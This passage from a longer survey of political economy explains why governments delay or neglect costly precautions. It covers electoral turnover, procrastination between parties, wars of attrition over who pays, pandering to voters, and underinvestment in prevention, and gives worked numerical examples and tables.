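Other commitments can serve the same purpose. In *Sticks vs Carrots*, Behmer (2023) finds that when two parties differ enough on climate policy, the greener one does best to subsidize investments that its rival cannot reverse. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler (2024) find that more countries sign environmental treaties when politics is unstable and polarized, because a treaty can bind the next government.

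### Do parties care less when they are out of office?

These results all require w to be below 1. Aguiar and Amador suggest that w may be below 1 because parties disagree about what to buy, because incumbents direct a larger share of spending to themselves and their supporters, or because holding office changes how politicians weigh the present against the future.

The argument about shares is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how quickly supporters' satisfaction levels off as they receive more. Imagine that a party's supporters receive 80 percent of public spending when it governs and 20 percent when it does not. They get more of each extra dollar when their party is in office, but they also have more already, so each dollar they receive matters less to them. Aguiar and Amador acknowledge in a footnote that their assumption holds only if the first effect is stronger. If satisfaction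 rises with the square root of what supporters receive, w is 0.5. If it rises with the logarithm, the two effects cancel and w is 1, the same borderline as in the debt model where parties divide the budget between two programs. If satisfaction levels off faster still, as with the function −1/c, w is 4 and the party wants to save for its years in opposition.

Many economists think that people's satisfaction levels off at least as fast as the logarithm. Prosperi (2015), in *Essays on the Political Economy Debt in Emerging Countries*, reports joint work with Roberto Pancrazi showing that, in this case, disagreement between parties over who gets the money makes governments save. The incentive to borrow returns through a different mechanism when voters judge the government by recent economic performance, because the government's choices then affect its chance of re-election.

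Wanting the perks of office can also lead politicians to save. *Future Rent Seeking and Current Public Savings* (Caballero and Yared 2010) finds that such politicians overspend only if the economy is stable relative to their hold on power. In a boom, an incumbent who expects to stay in office but fears a downturn may save more than a benevolent planner would, in order to fund those perks later.

p can also change. In *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor 2017), weak growth makes a government less likely to win re-election and therefore more shortsighted. If a downturn lowered p from 0.7 to 0.3 in every later term, with w = 0.5, b would fall from 0.85 to 0.65. A government would be least willing to pay for a precaution when its economy was doing badly.

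These objections apply mainly to spending that parties divide among their supporters. A w below 1 is easier to defend when an incumbent values spending for its own sake, or when the parties want such different things that each gets little from the other's programs. None of these papers measures w directly.

### Parties that outlive their leaders

The formula for b describes what an incumbent wants if it takes the behavior of later governments as given. But parties face each other for decades and can make their own restraint depend on their rivals'. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Essays in macroeconomics and political economy*, Amador models two parties that alternate in power and can each spend the government's whole income during their turn. If both do so, neither gains by changing course alone, but this is the worst outcome they can settle into. Because both parties are long-lived, they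 might coordinate on saving more.

Cunha and Ornelas (2014), in *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, work out when such restraint can last. In their model, parties get extra benefits from public spending while in office, which gives them quasi-hyperbolic preferences. Each party limits its spending as long as every earlier government has done so. If one government breaks this pattern, every party overspends whenever it governs from then on.

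The example of safety worth 11 can show how the threat works if each government must now renew the precaution every term at a cost of 10. A government that expected its successors to let the precaution lapse would lose 0.65 by renewing it, so it would not renew. If a single lapse would end the precaution for good, the government compares the cost of 10 now with a gain of 3.5 in every later term, which is 11 in safety less an expected cost of 7.5. Those later gains are worth 19.8 today, so the government renews. If the party had a 90 percent chance of holding office in each later term, it would expect to bear more of the later costs itself. The gains would then be worth only 8.5 today, and the government would let the precaution lapse.

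Frequent turnover causes present bias, but it can also help parties overcome it, because a party that expects to spend most of its time in opposition gains a lot from its rivals' restraint and gives up little in return. Cunha and Ornelas find that turnover can help when governments cannot borrow. If the extra benefits of office are too large, however, no amount of competition will sustain fully efficient spending.

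Public debt can reverse the effect of competition. A government that breaks the agreement can borrow up to the limit and leave its successors with little to spend. It holds back only if it expects to return to office, which becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. Cunha and Ornelas describe the evidence on turnover and spending as ambiguous. The study they consider closest to their own compared localities in Sierra Leone, where British colonial authorities had fixed the number of potential rulers in the late nineteenth century. Localities with more potential rulers later did better on several measures of development. Those rulers could not borrow much, so the result fits the version of the model without debt.

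The possibility of restraint makes the theory's predictions less definite, because the same two parties, with the same b, might keep up a precaution for decades or never pay for it, depending on what each expects of the other. Individual leaders also have less to lose than their parties. Harstad cites research by Conconi and Sahuguet in which term limits shorten politicians' horizons and make international cooperation harder to sustain. The threat of punishment works best for a precaution already in place, where a lapse is easy to see and punish. Before any government has acted, a party that waits has broken no agreement and may hope that its rival will go first.

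## A two-party model in which each government waits for the other

Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, study a precaution that no government has yet taken. Two parties compete for office, and both agree that the precaution is worth its cost. Neither party is more impatient than the citizens, but for some costs, each government still leaves the precaution to a later one. Furusawa and Lai have in mind cases such as pension reform, trade liberalization and the New Orleans flood defenses. Governments left those defenses weak for years before Hurricane Katrina, although the public knew that the city was vulnerable.

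### The project and the parties

The project's whole cost, c, falls in the term in which a government carries it out, and the project yields a benefit of 1 in that term and every later one. With a discount factor of d, these benefits are worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) to citizens when the project starts. If d is 0.85, that comes to 6.67, so citizens gain from any project that costs less than this.

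The parties use the same d, but a party in opposition multiplies both the project's costs and its benefits by w. Furusawa and Lai reason that a ruling party has more political capital when the public is better off, which makes its other policies easier to carry out, and that a term in which the public bears a large cost uses up that capital. In an earlier version of the work, *Endogenous Present-Biasedness and Policy Implementation* (2005), they also say that an opposition party sees the government's success as a threat to its own standing.

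As in the previous section, these assumptions make each government present-biased. In the simplest case, each party has an even chance of governing in any later term (p = 0.5) and places no value on the project while in opposition (w = 0), so b is 0.5. An incumbent that acts today counts the full cost and this term's full benefit, but only half of the benefits in later terms. Those later benefits are worth 0.5 × 0.85/0.15 = 2.83 to it today, so acting is worth 3.83 − c.

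If the incumbent leaves the project to the next government, it loses this term's benefit of 1. It also avoids paying c now and faces an expected cost of only 0.5 × 0.85 × c = 0.425c, because it may be in opposition when the project is paid for. Waiting therefore saves the incumbent 0.575c, which is more than the lost benefit if c is above 1.74.

Suppose the project costs 2.5. Acting now is then worth 1.33 to the incumbent, waiting is worth 1.77 if the next government is certain to act whichever party wins, and the incumbent gets nothing if no government ever acts. The incumbent would therefore most like the next government to act, but would rather act itself than see the project abandoned. Its rival ranks the outcomes the same way when in office.

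### Outcomes as the cost rises

A government's choice therefore depends on what it expects the next government to do. Furusawa and Lai look for equilibria, in which neither party could do better by changing its own strategy. They start with stationary equilibria, in which a party behaves the same way every time it takes office, whatever earlier governments did.

If the project costs less than 1.74, whichever party is in office carries it out at once. Present bias does no harm in this case, because even a government that discounts the future too heavily finds the project worth doing immediately.

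When the cost is between 1.74 and 3.83, the model has three equilibria. In two of them, one party acts whenever it is in office and the other never does. The party that acts knows its rival won't, and it prefers acting to leaving the project undone. At a cost of 2.5, it gets 1.33 when it acts, while the party that holds out can expect 2.09 even when it is in office, so each would rather be the one that holds out. Because the parties are identical, the model doesn't determine which one holds out.

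In the third equilibrium, both parties act with some probability each time they are in office. That probability has to leave the other party indifferent between acting and waiting. If a party's rival were more likely to act than this, the party would always wait, and if the rival were less likely to, it would always act. With w = 0 and no incumbency advantage, the probability is

[dp − (1 − d)(c − 1)] / [d(1 − p)(c − 1)].

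For a cost of 2.5, the probability that a government acts in a given term is 0.2/0.6375, or about 0.31. On average, 2.2 terms pass before a government acts, which is almost nine years if terms last four years. The delay reduces the project's value to citizens by about a quarter. The model can describe politicians who don't choose at random, as long as each party is unsure what the other will do.

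If the project's cost is above 3.83, a government loses by acting even if no other government ever will, so in a stationary equilibrium the project never happens. Citizens would still gain from it at any cost up to 6.67. The table shows how quickly the project's prospects worsen as the cost rises. For the middle range of costs, it uses the equilibrium in which each government acts with some probability.

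| Cost of the project | Citizens' net gain if done at once | Chance that a government acts in a given term | Average wait, in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.17 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 4.67 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.17 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | 3.67 | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.17 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 4.0 | 2.67 | 0 | Never happens |

These thresholds are sensitive to w. If parties care half as much about the project in opposition as in office, the thresholds rise from 1.74 and 3.83 to 2.76 and 5.25, and a government immediately carries out the project that costs 2.5. If they care equally in and out of office, no government delays a worthwhile project.

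The 2005 version also has equilibria that work like deadlines. With a cost of 2.5, the project is worth 1.33 to the incumbent if done now, 1.77 if done next term, 1.51 if done in two terms and 1.28 if done in three. The incumbent would therefore rather wait one or two terms than act now, but would rather act now than wait three. If everyone expects the government to act in a particular term, and expects a three-term wait if it doesn't, the party in office that term will act. Any of the first three terms can be the deadline. Furusawa and Lai suggest that parties might settle on whichever date the first government announces, and it would announce the one it likes best, which in this example is next term. A government's promise that the next one will act can then come true, even though the government making the promise cannot enforce it.

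### Why the incumbent wants a later government to act

An incumbent in this model sincerely wants the project to go ahead, but later. This differs most clearly from plain impatience when the project is expensive. If the cost is 5, a government loses 1.17 by acting itself but gains 0.71 if the next government acts instead, because it may then be in opposition and bear none of the cost, while it still expects to be in office for half of the later benefits.

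A merely impatient government starts a project at once or never, because if it doesn't want the project today, it won't want it later either. Furusawa and Lai point out that impatience alone therefore cannot explain a delay that eventually ends.

Harstad and Kessler find the same gap between plan and action in their model of environmental treaties. Each government wants its successors to cut pollution 1/b times as much as they will, or a third more when b = 0.75.

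Politicians' statements are poor evidence for either account, because a politician who wants only to look concerned can also call for action after the next election. A better test is whether a government is willing to bind its successor. A government that wants the next one to act would gain from requiring it to, while a merely impatient government that opposes the project would not.

### A dominant party

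Suppose one party has a 70 percent chance of governing in any later term. It expects to be in office for most of the benefits, so it will accept a higher cost. It acts whatever its rival does if the cost is below 2.47, and never acts if the cost is above 4.97. For the weaker party, the corresponding figures are 1.34 and 2.70.

When one party dominates elections, a low-cost project can be delayed. If both parties are equally likely to hold office, whichever one governs carries out a project costing 1.5 at once. If the odds are 70–30, the weaker party leaves the project undone when it governs, because the stronger party will probably return soon and do it. The chance that the project is carried out in a given term falls from 1 to 0.7. Dominance makes a project costing 4.5 more likely, however. Evenly matched parties would never carry it out, but at 70–30 the stronger party does so as soon as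 it takes office, which raises the chance from zero to 0.7.

Furusawa and Lai give the example of China, whose high-speed rail network grew from 649 km in 2008 to nearly 8,400 km a few years later. They suggest that countries with more evenly matched parties, such as the United States, act quickly on cheap measures like food safety and slowly on expensive ones. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it is weak because a one-party state differs from a democracy in much more than the ruling party's chance of staying in office.

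An incumbency advantage also makes action more likely. If the party in office always has a 70 percent chance of winning the next election, the thresholds rise from 1.74 to 2.47 and from 3.83 to 4.09. An incumbent that postpones the project is then less likely to avoid its cost, because it will probably still be in office next term. But the advantage can also make the incumbent prefer a later date. For a project costing 3.5, the preferred date is two terms away instead of one.

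### Doing the project in steps

Some projects can be done in parts, as when a government cuts a tariff partway. If half the cut costs half as much and brings half the benefit, Furusawa and Lai find another equilibrium in the middle range of costs. Each government completes a fixed fraction of what remains, equal to the probability with which it would otherwise have carried out the whole project. With a cost of 2.5, each government does 31 percent of what its predecessors left, so the project is 31 percent complete after one term, 53 percent after two and 68 percent after three. Citizens get the same value on average as when governments act with some probability, but progress is steady rather than left to chance.

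Working in steps can also let governments make progress on projects that cost more than 3.83, which no government will carry out in a stationary equilibrium. Each government agrees to do a small fraction of what remains, under the threat that all work stops for good if any government fails to do its share. Suppose the cost is 5 and the agreed fraction is a tenth. Measured against what remains of the project, a government loses 0.12 on its own step and gains 0.27 from the steps it expects later governments to take. It therefore does its share, since it would get nothing more from the project if it skipped its turn.

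In the symmetric example, this cooperation is possible for costs up to about 5.93. The steps must be small, so that most of the work is always left to later governments. The project must also never quite finish, because the government that did the last piece would bear a cost with no later steps to make up for it. For the same reason, the threat does not work for a project that cannot be split up, since the first government to act would also be the last and would lose by acting.

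The threat's weak point is that, after a lapse, both parties would have to abandon a project they both want done, even though they could agree to start again. A government that expected to be forgiven would have less reason to do its share. The threat is at least consistent within the model, because neither party gains by continuing alone if each believes the other has stopped for good.

### Voters who reward action

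In the model so far, the project has had no effect on elections. Furusawa and Lai then suppose that voters reward the party that carries it out with a better chance of re-election in every later term. This makes each party more willing to act, because it expects more time in office to enjoy the benefits and because its chances of winning elections would fall if its rival acted first.

A modest electoral reward for acting greatly shortens the delay. Suppose that carrying out the project raises a party's chance of re-election from 50 to 60 percent whenever it is in office. For a project costing 2.5, the chance that a government acts in a given term then rises from 0.31 to 0.76, and the average wait falls from 2.2 terms to 0.3.

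Under some conditions, though, the reward can increase delay. Without it, the weaker of the two unequal parties would never carry out a project that costs 2.8. The stronger party knows this and acts as soon as it is in office, so the average wait is about 0.4 terms. A reward from voters that raises the acting party's re-election chance by five percentage points is just enough to make the weaker party willing to act if its rival won't. The stronger party can then leave the project to the weaker one, which holds office only 30 percent of the time. In that equilibrium, the average wait is 2.3 terms. This result requires a cost within a narrow range, and the parties might still settle on the equilibrium in which the stronger one acts.

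Furusawa and Lai conclude that well-informed, farsighted voters could reduce procrastination by mobilizing others like themselves and explaining the project's costs and benefits to the public. This assumes that voters approve of the government's decision to act. If they punish the government instead, the same formulas give longer delays. When acting lowers a party's later chance of re-election from 50 to 40 percent, the chance that a government carries out the project costing 2.5 falls to 0.17 per term, and the average wait rises to nearly five terms.

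### The war of attrition over who pays

Economists had an earlier explanation for delays that everyone regrets. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, ask why countries let deficits and inflation continue for years after it is obvious that taxes must rise. In their model, two groups agree that new taxes are needed but not on who should pay them. One group must accept the larger share, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Biologists had used the same model, called a war of attrition, for two animals fighting over a prize.

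While the dispute lasts, the government covers part of its bills in harmful ways, such as printing money, and lets its debt grow. Each group knows how much this hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. Let L be the share of the new taxes that falls on the loser, r the interest rate, and g the fraction of the necessary revenue that the government raises by harmful means in the meantime. Let k be a group's own loss for each dollar raised in that way, and h the chance per year that its rival gives in. The group stops holding out when

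h × (2L − 1)/r = g × (k + ½ − L).

The left side is the expected gain from holding out a little longer. The winner pays 1 − L instead of L every year from then on, saving 2L − 1 a year, and dividing by r gives the present value. The right side is the cost of waiting. Both sides are in units of the yearly tax bill needed to balance the budget. With invented values of L = 0.7, r = 0.05, g = 0.5 and k = 0.6, winning is worth eight years' taxes and a year of waiting costs a fifth of a year's taxes. The group holds out as long as it sees more than a 2.5 percent chance per year that its rival will give in. If the loser's share is only 0.6, the group gives up once that chance falls to about 6 percent, so a more unequal division makes the fight last longer.

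The delay ends because each side learns about the other by waiting. A group that suffers badly gives in early, so with each month that passes without a concession, both sides learn that the other is tougher than they had thought. The side with the higher costs then concedes, perhaps on terms it had earlier refused. If the two sides share the burden equally, they have nothing to fight over and the government stabilizes at once. It also stabilizes at once if both sides know each other's costs, because the weaker one can see that it will lose. *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Martinelli and Escorza, 2004) similarly finds that a known difference in the costs of delay shortens the expected wait, and that accurate shared information may eliminate it.

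France in the 1920s is Alesina and Drazen's textbook example. In the fall of 1922, a centrist finance minister proposed to raise income taxes by 20 percent across the board. Conservatives, who preferred indirect taxes that fell mostly on the poor, voted against it, and so did Socialists, who wanted a tax on capital. France took no fiscal action for the next eighteen months, while inflation rose and investors moved their money abroad. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilized the franc in 1926 with a program that closely resembled his failed program of 1924. By 1926 the right had consolidated its power, and most of the burden fell on the working class. In Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, the government stabilized quickly after the war, in ways that suited Conservative voters.

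Furusawa and Lai describe their model as a kind of war of attrition between parties made present-biased by the risk of defeat. It shares a basic structure with Alesina and Drazen's model, in which each side wants the outcome but hopes the other will bear the burden. In both, delay disappears once the sides have the same stake in who bears it. Alesina and Drazen's groups are both present throughout and can block each other, so a settlement requires one of them to concede. But in Furusawa and Lai's model, the party in office can act alone, and whichever party acts bears the burden. The parties also learn nothing from waiting, so after ten terms of inaction the next government is exactly as likely to act as the first was.

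Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, argue that both sides have reason to hold out just before an election, in case the result shows which of them is stronger. Simsek and Yildiz likewise link approaching elections to gridlock in political bargaining. Across a large sample of countries, Alesina and colleagues find that governments are more likely to stabilize soon after an election, when they are new to office, when one party controls both the executive and the legislature, and in a crisis. The finding about crises is hard to interpret, since a country without a crisis has little to stabilize. The other findings fit a war of attrition well, but a new government with a large majority can do many things more easily for reasons unrelated to a rival's resolve.

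### Assumptions that matter most

The basic version of Furusawa and Lai's model assumes that outside forces decide elections, because the project is one of many and too small to affect the result. That is reasonable for a bridge, but a measure that slowed the whole economy would be an election issue in its own right. The examples with rewards and punishments show how much even a ten-point change in the election odds can matter.

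The model also assumes that a party in opposition discounts the project's benefits as well as its costs. As earlier sections noted, this is doubtful for protection against a catastrophe. Suppose instead that parties always value the benefits fully and only the cost weighs more heavily on the party in office. In the symmetric example, governments still start to delay at a cost of 1.74, because their incentive to leave the cost to the other party is unchanged. But acting is now worth 6.67 − c to the incumbent, so no worthwhile project is permanently neglected. A project costing 5, which no government would carry out in a stationary equilibrium of the original model, now has a 12 percent chance of going ahead each term, which implies an average delay of seven or eight terms.

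In the two-party model, no later government can undo the project once it is complete. A flood barrier nearly fits this assumption, but a law or treaty that depends on later governments to keep it in force does not. UC3nomics' *How electoral competition can hinder the search for good reforms* describes a different model, in which an opposition party may promise to repeal a new reform to win votes, even when the reform is beneficial. An incumbent that expects repeal has less to gain from acting.

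Finally, waiting carries no danger in this model. A government that leaves the project to its successor forgoes one term's benefit, but the next government finds the same project at the same price, and it is never too late to act. In Alesina and Drazen's model, by contrast, debt and its harmful financing grow for as long as the dispute lasts, and groups that suffer more from this give in sooner.

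## Elections, pandering and the neglect of prevention

In Furusawa and Lai's basic model, parties delay a project because they may be out of office later, not because they are trying to win votes. In other models, incumbents neglect the future because they want to win re-election.

The best-known early version of this idea is William Nordhaus's 1975 model of the political business cycle. Voters in the model have short memories, so a government can stimulate the economy before an election and leave the inflation until afterwards. This requires voters to be fooled every time. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1990 that a cycle can occur even without gullible voters. In his model, leaders know how competent they are but voters don't, so a competent leader cuts taxes or spends on visible things before an election to prove their competence, at the expense of investment that voters would notice only later.

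### Investment that voters cannot see

Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, borrow Rogoff's political setting but assume that even politicians do not know their own ability at the start. The country's performance in the first term, such as income per person, rises with the incumbent's ability, effort and luck, and falls with the amount the incumbent invests for the future, which pays off in the second term. After the first term, voters choose between the incumbent and an unknown challenger. They see performance but not effort or investment, and they re-elect the incumbent if performance suggests above-average ability.

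An incumbent can therefore look abler by quietly investing less. Let V be the value of another term in office, and let s be the amount by which one more unit of performance raises the chance of re-election. The incumbent stops investing when

d × f′(i) = 1 + d × s × V,

where f′(i) is next term's return on the last unit invested. Citizens would prefer it to continue until d × f′(i) = 1. The extra term, d × s × V, is the electoral cost of looking less able.

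Suppose d is 0.85, another term is worth two units of performance, and ability and luck together have a standard deviation of one unit. Then s is about 0.4, and the incumbent stops investing when the last unit still returns 1.68 for every 1 spent. If the total return rises with the square root of investment, the incumbent invests 36 percent of the efficient amount.

Voters in this model know that incumbents underinvest and allow for it, so an incumbent has an even chance of re-election, just as if nobody underinvested. But a single incumbent who invested the efficient amount would cut their chance of re-election from 50 to 32 percent, because voters would mistake the weaker performance for weaker ability. Bonfiglioli and Gancia quote Jean-Claude Juncker, then a leading European politician, who said that leaders know what to do but not "how to get reelected once we have done it".

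Better information helps only if voters can rely on it completely. Voters will ignore an imperfect report on investment, since they already know what an incumbent in this position would choose and will attribute any discrepancy to error in the report. If there is a 50 percent chance that most voters learn the exact amount, the electoral penalty halves and investment rises to 56 percent of the efficient level in the example. Even without better information, the incumbent chooses efficiently when a policy's costs and benefits both arrive before the election, because whatever is best for citizens also makes performance look best.

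### Why uncertainty can reduce myopia

In the model, a more turbulent economy makes incumbents less myopic. When luck accounts for more of the performance voters see, they can infer less from it about ability, so cutting investment wins fewer votes. If the standard deviation in the example doubles, investment rises from 36 to 56 percent of the efficient level. An incumbent who then invested the full efficient amount would lower their chance of re-election only from 50 to 44 percent.

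Turbulence also makes hard work less useful for an incumbent's re-election, so effort falls by a fifth in the example, and more lucky but incompetent politicians stay in office. Citizens gain on balance only if long-term policy matters enough compared with effort and with choosing able leaders. A one-term limit restores efficient investment at once, but it also removes the reward for effort and stops voters from keeping a good leader. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that such a limit can be worthwhile only when the private rewards of office are high and long-term policy is especially important.

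They also report a correlation that fits the theory. In 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000, governments reduced deficits more after volatile periods, measured by how much output had varied around its potential over the previous five years. When volatility was one percentage point above its average of 1.85, the deficit was lower by 0.35 percent of GDP. For the average country, that is the difference between the deficit rising by 0.2 points and falling by 0.15. The result held after they allowed for growth, fiscal crises and the timing of elections.

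This supports the model only loosely. The model concerns investment that voters cannot see, whereas budget deficits are published. A government can also shrink its deficit by cutting that kind of investment. Lenders may demand more fiscal discipline from governments in volatile economies, whatever voters think.

### Pandering when voters doubt a threat

Voters can often see what the government has decided but cannot tell whether it was right. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, study an official who knows which of two actions is better. Voters have only an opinion about which is better, and that opinion makes one action popular. They also don't know whether the official shares their interests. The official wants to stay in office and to leave a legacy by being the one who took the action he or she believes in.

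Suppose an incumbent who shares the voters' interests has private evidence that a threat is real and that a costly precaution is worthwhile. Voters think there is a 30 percent chance that the threat is real, and they would rather not pay for the precaution. The incumbent values taking the action he or she believes is right at 1 and winning another term at 2. With probability q, voters learn before the election whether the threat was real, and they then re-elect the incumbent only if he or she chose correctly. If they learn nothing, they re-elect the incumbent only if he or she skipped the precaution.

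An incumbent who ignores the threat keeps office, which is worth 2, unless the truth becomes known. If that happens with probability q, the expected payoff is 2(1 − q). An incumbent who takes the precaution gains a legacy worth 1 but keeps office only if the truth becomes known, so the expected payoff is 1 + 2q.

| Chance that the truth emerges before the election (q) | Value of ignoring the threat | Value of taking the precaution | Incumbent's choice |
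|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Ignores it |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Ignores it |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Indifferent |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Takes the precaution |

In general, if another term is worth v times as much as the legacy, pandering pays when

v × (1 − 2q) > 1.

With v = 4, the incumbent panders unless q is at least 0.375. If q is at least one half, an incumbent will not pander in this way, no matter how much they want to hold office.

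Voters have reason to be suspicious of an incumbent who takes the precaution, even though some honest incumbents would take it. If 60 percent of officials share the voters' interests, the rest want the opposite, and all of them follow their own views, voters who see the incumbent ignore the threat will put the chance that the incumbent shares their interests at 78 percent. If the incumbent takes the precaution, they will put it at only 39 percent. When every official who wants re-election panders, voters can't tell those officials apart by their choices. But Maskin and Tirole show that a few officials who don't care about re-election are enough to keep voters suspicious.

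The example assumes that voters are equally likely to learn the truth after either choice. This assumption favors prevention, because a precaution that works may leave no trace of the danger. If voters have a 0.4 chance of learning the truth after inaction but no chance after the precaution, ignoring the threat is worth 1.2 to the incumbent and acting is worth only 1. The incumbent then panders, although it would have acted if the chance were 0.4 in both cases.

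Maskin and Tirole point out that leaders have less reason to pander on momentous decisions, such as whether to go to war, because they attach more of their legacy to them. If doing the right thing about the threat were worth 3 to the incumbent instead of 1, the incumbent would take the precaution even if the truth could never emerge before the election. The model therefore predicts pandering where the leader's personal stake in being right is small compared with the value of keeping the job, which does not mean that pandering will be greatest on the largest risks.

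A leader who expects to pander has little reason to seek expert advice. When information is costly, Maskin and Tirole find that elected officials are less willing than unelected ones to pay to learn which action is best, although they will pay for opinion polls. They conclude that unelected officials may be better suited to highly technical decisions. Independent evaluators, such as the US government's audit office, can help by making voters more likely to learn before an election whether an official's decision was right. These evaluators should probably not face election themselves, since they might pander too.

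If voters are likely enough to learn the truth, an official who wants re-election will do what is best for them, even if the official's own interests differ, in order to look good later. For some values, such as v = 4 and q = 0.3, all ambitious incumbents may pander to current opinion or all may do the right thing, depending on what voters and officials expect of each other.

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a related model in 2001. As Maskin and Tirole explain, the executive in that model wants to prove competence rather than good intentions. Less competent executives misread the evidence more often, so an unpopular decision looks like a mistake until events prove it right. Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2011) called this an "asymmetric burden of proof" and summed up the advice to an ambitious leader as "When in doubt, do the popular thing."

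But the executive in their model does not always pander. An unpopular policy that serves the public can improve the chance of re-election, depending on how strong the challenger is and how likely voters are to learn the results. An executive who is heading for defeat may even choose a policy that is both unpopular and wrong, because there is little to lose by gambling on a success that would change voters' minds.

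Having more informed people in parliament does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, legislators with private evidence about the best policy sometimes misrepresent that evidence to their colleagues, so that the legislature adopts the popular policy instead.

### Preparing for a crisis that may not come

Voters rarely see how well a government has prepared for disasters, and rarely find out whether it needed to. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a policymaker who wants to keep the job. In their model, voters see how things turned out, but not the policymaker's ability or actions. If a crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects it and works on whatever makes life better when no crisis happens, even if the crisis could be catastrophic and voters would be better off with preparation.

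A rough calculation shows how a policymaker's interest in preparing for a crisis can differ from that of citizens. Suppose that if a crisis comes, a policymaker who prepared is certain to be re-elected and one who didn't is certain to lose office. If no crisis comes, having worked on everyday services instead adds five percentage points to the chance of re-election. A policymaker who cares only about keeping the job will prepare if the chance of a crisis is above about 5 percent. If an unprepared crisis would harm citizens 100 times as much as better services would help them, they will want preparation whenever the chance is above about 1 percent. If the crisis were ten times worse, the citizens' threshold would fall to 0.1 percent, but the policymaker's would stay at 5 percent because voters can impose no penalty worse than removal from office.

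Making preparation visible would not necessarily help. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model politicians whose motives are hidden from voters. The voters are fully rational and know for certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention for the voters' own good, yet they re-elect these incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

Suppose the right amount to spend on flood defenses is 10. Most politicians are honest, but a few have friends in the construction business and want to spend as much as possible. If incumbents normally spend 6, voters will suspect that anyone who proposes 10 has friends in construction, and will reject them. Honest and dishonest incumbents therefore both spend 6 to get re-elected. Voters know that 6 is too low, but they have no reason to remove an incumbent who spends it, since a challenger would also spend 6.

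Distrust of this kind has some experimental support. In a game designed for *Who Do You Trust?*, leaders knew the true cost of preventing a disaster and could exaggerate it, and citizens contributed less when leaders stood to gain from doing so, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*

Neither model requires shortsighted voters. Nor does Steven Callander and Davin Raiha's model of policies that outlast the government that adopts them, such as bridges and social programs. In their model, a government accountable to voters who are not myopic still invests too little, deliberately wastes money on projects it never uses, and chooses some policies when others would leave everyone better off. These failures result from the combination of durable policy and regular elections. One government's policies are still in place at the next election and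 affect what every candidate can offer, so an incumbent chooses policies with that election in mind.

### When voters themselves are present-biased

*Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models voters who are themselves biased toward the present. These voters know they have this bias and try to protect their savings from temptation, while the candidates care only about winning.

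Suppose each voter has 100 to spend over the next two terms, with no interest and no ordinary discounting. Satisfaction follows the logarithm of spending, and the present-bias factor b is 0.75. Planning ahead, the voter wants to spend 50 in each term. When the first term arrives, the same voter would rather spend 57 and leave 43. To prevent this, the voter locks 50 in an asset that nobody can sell early, as with many pension plans.

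An election then follows, in which both candidates offer every voter a payment of 7, which the government will borrow now and recover through taxes in the following term. Voters accept, and the payment undoes the protection they had arranged. If they foresee this and lock away 57 instead, they will want a payment of 14 at the election. The government ends up borrowing as much as the law allows. With a legal limit of 30, voters lock away 80, receive 30, and still spend 50 in each term. With no limit, they cannot lock away enough to offset the payment, and they spend 57 in the first term and 43 in the second.

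Even when voters keep to their plan, the government carries a debt that achieves nothing, and the taxes needed to repay it may do damage. Voters in the example still vote for the debt as long as the damage is less than a third of the amount borrowed. A voter cannot prevent this by saving differently, because one person's savings don't change how everyone else votes.

Electing more patient politicians would not help either, because a candidate who refused to offer the payment would lose. Bisin and colleagues see this as an argument for balanced-budget rules. Tabellini and Alesina had recommended such rules because today's majority may disagree with tomorrow's, but here voters disagree with their own earlier plans. The same logic applies to any costly precaution. Even if voters sincerely want it to begin next term, when that term comes they will elect whoever promises to postpone it.

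This problem may be avoidable when candidates do more than compete for immediate approval. Bisin and colleagues cite work by Hwang and Mollerstrom in which voters with the same kind of bias carry out reforms gradually and may choose a patient person to set the agenda.

### Safe seats and incumbents with nothing to prove

The turnover models of the earlier sections and the signaling models in this one differ on which incumbents look furthest ahead. In the turnover models, a safer seat generally means a longer horizon. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, the chance of re-election matters less than how much an incumbent can change it. Neither a leader who is certain to win nor one who is certain to lose has an electoral reason to impress voters.

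The table applies both ideas to the same four incumbents. The turnover column uses b = p + (1 − p)w with w = 0.5 and the same p in every later term. The signaling column uses the earlier investment example and adds a popularity lead or deficit that both voters and the incumbent know about.

| Incumbent | Chance of re-election | Turnover model: present-bias factor (b) | Signaling model: share of efficient investment |
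|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | 98% | 0.99 | 84% |
| In an even race | 50% | 0.75 | 36% |
| Far behind | 2% | 0.51 | 84% |
| Barred from running again | 0% | 0.50 | 100% |

Both theories predict little bias from an incumbent who is far ahead. They differ on the bottom two rows, where the turnover model predicts the most bias and the signaling model predicts little or none. A study of US presidents by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, reported by Newswise in 2004, found that those with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. That matches the signaling column at both ends, although unpopular positions are not always farsighted.

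The two effects work against each other for a president in a final term. Theory alone cannot show which matters more, but studies of governors and mayors facing term limits are a more direct test.

The theories also imply different remedies. In Alesina and Tabellini's debt model, voters already understand everything, so telling them more would change nothing. By contrast, an incumbent panders only because voters are unlikely to learn the truth in time, so a credible public assessment of the threat before the election could be enough to make the incumbent act.

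### When voters want more caution

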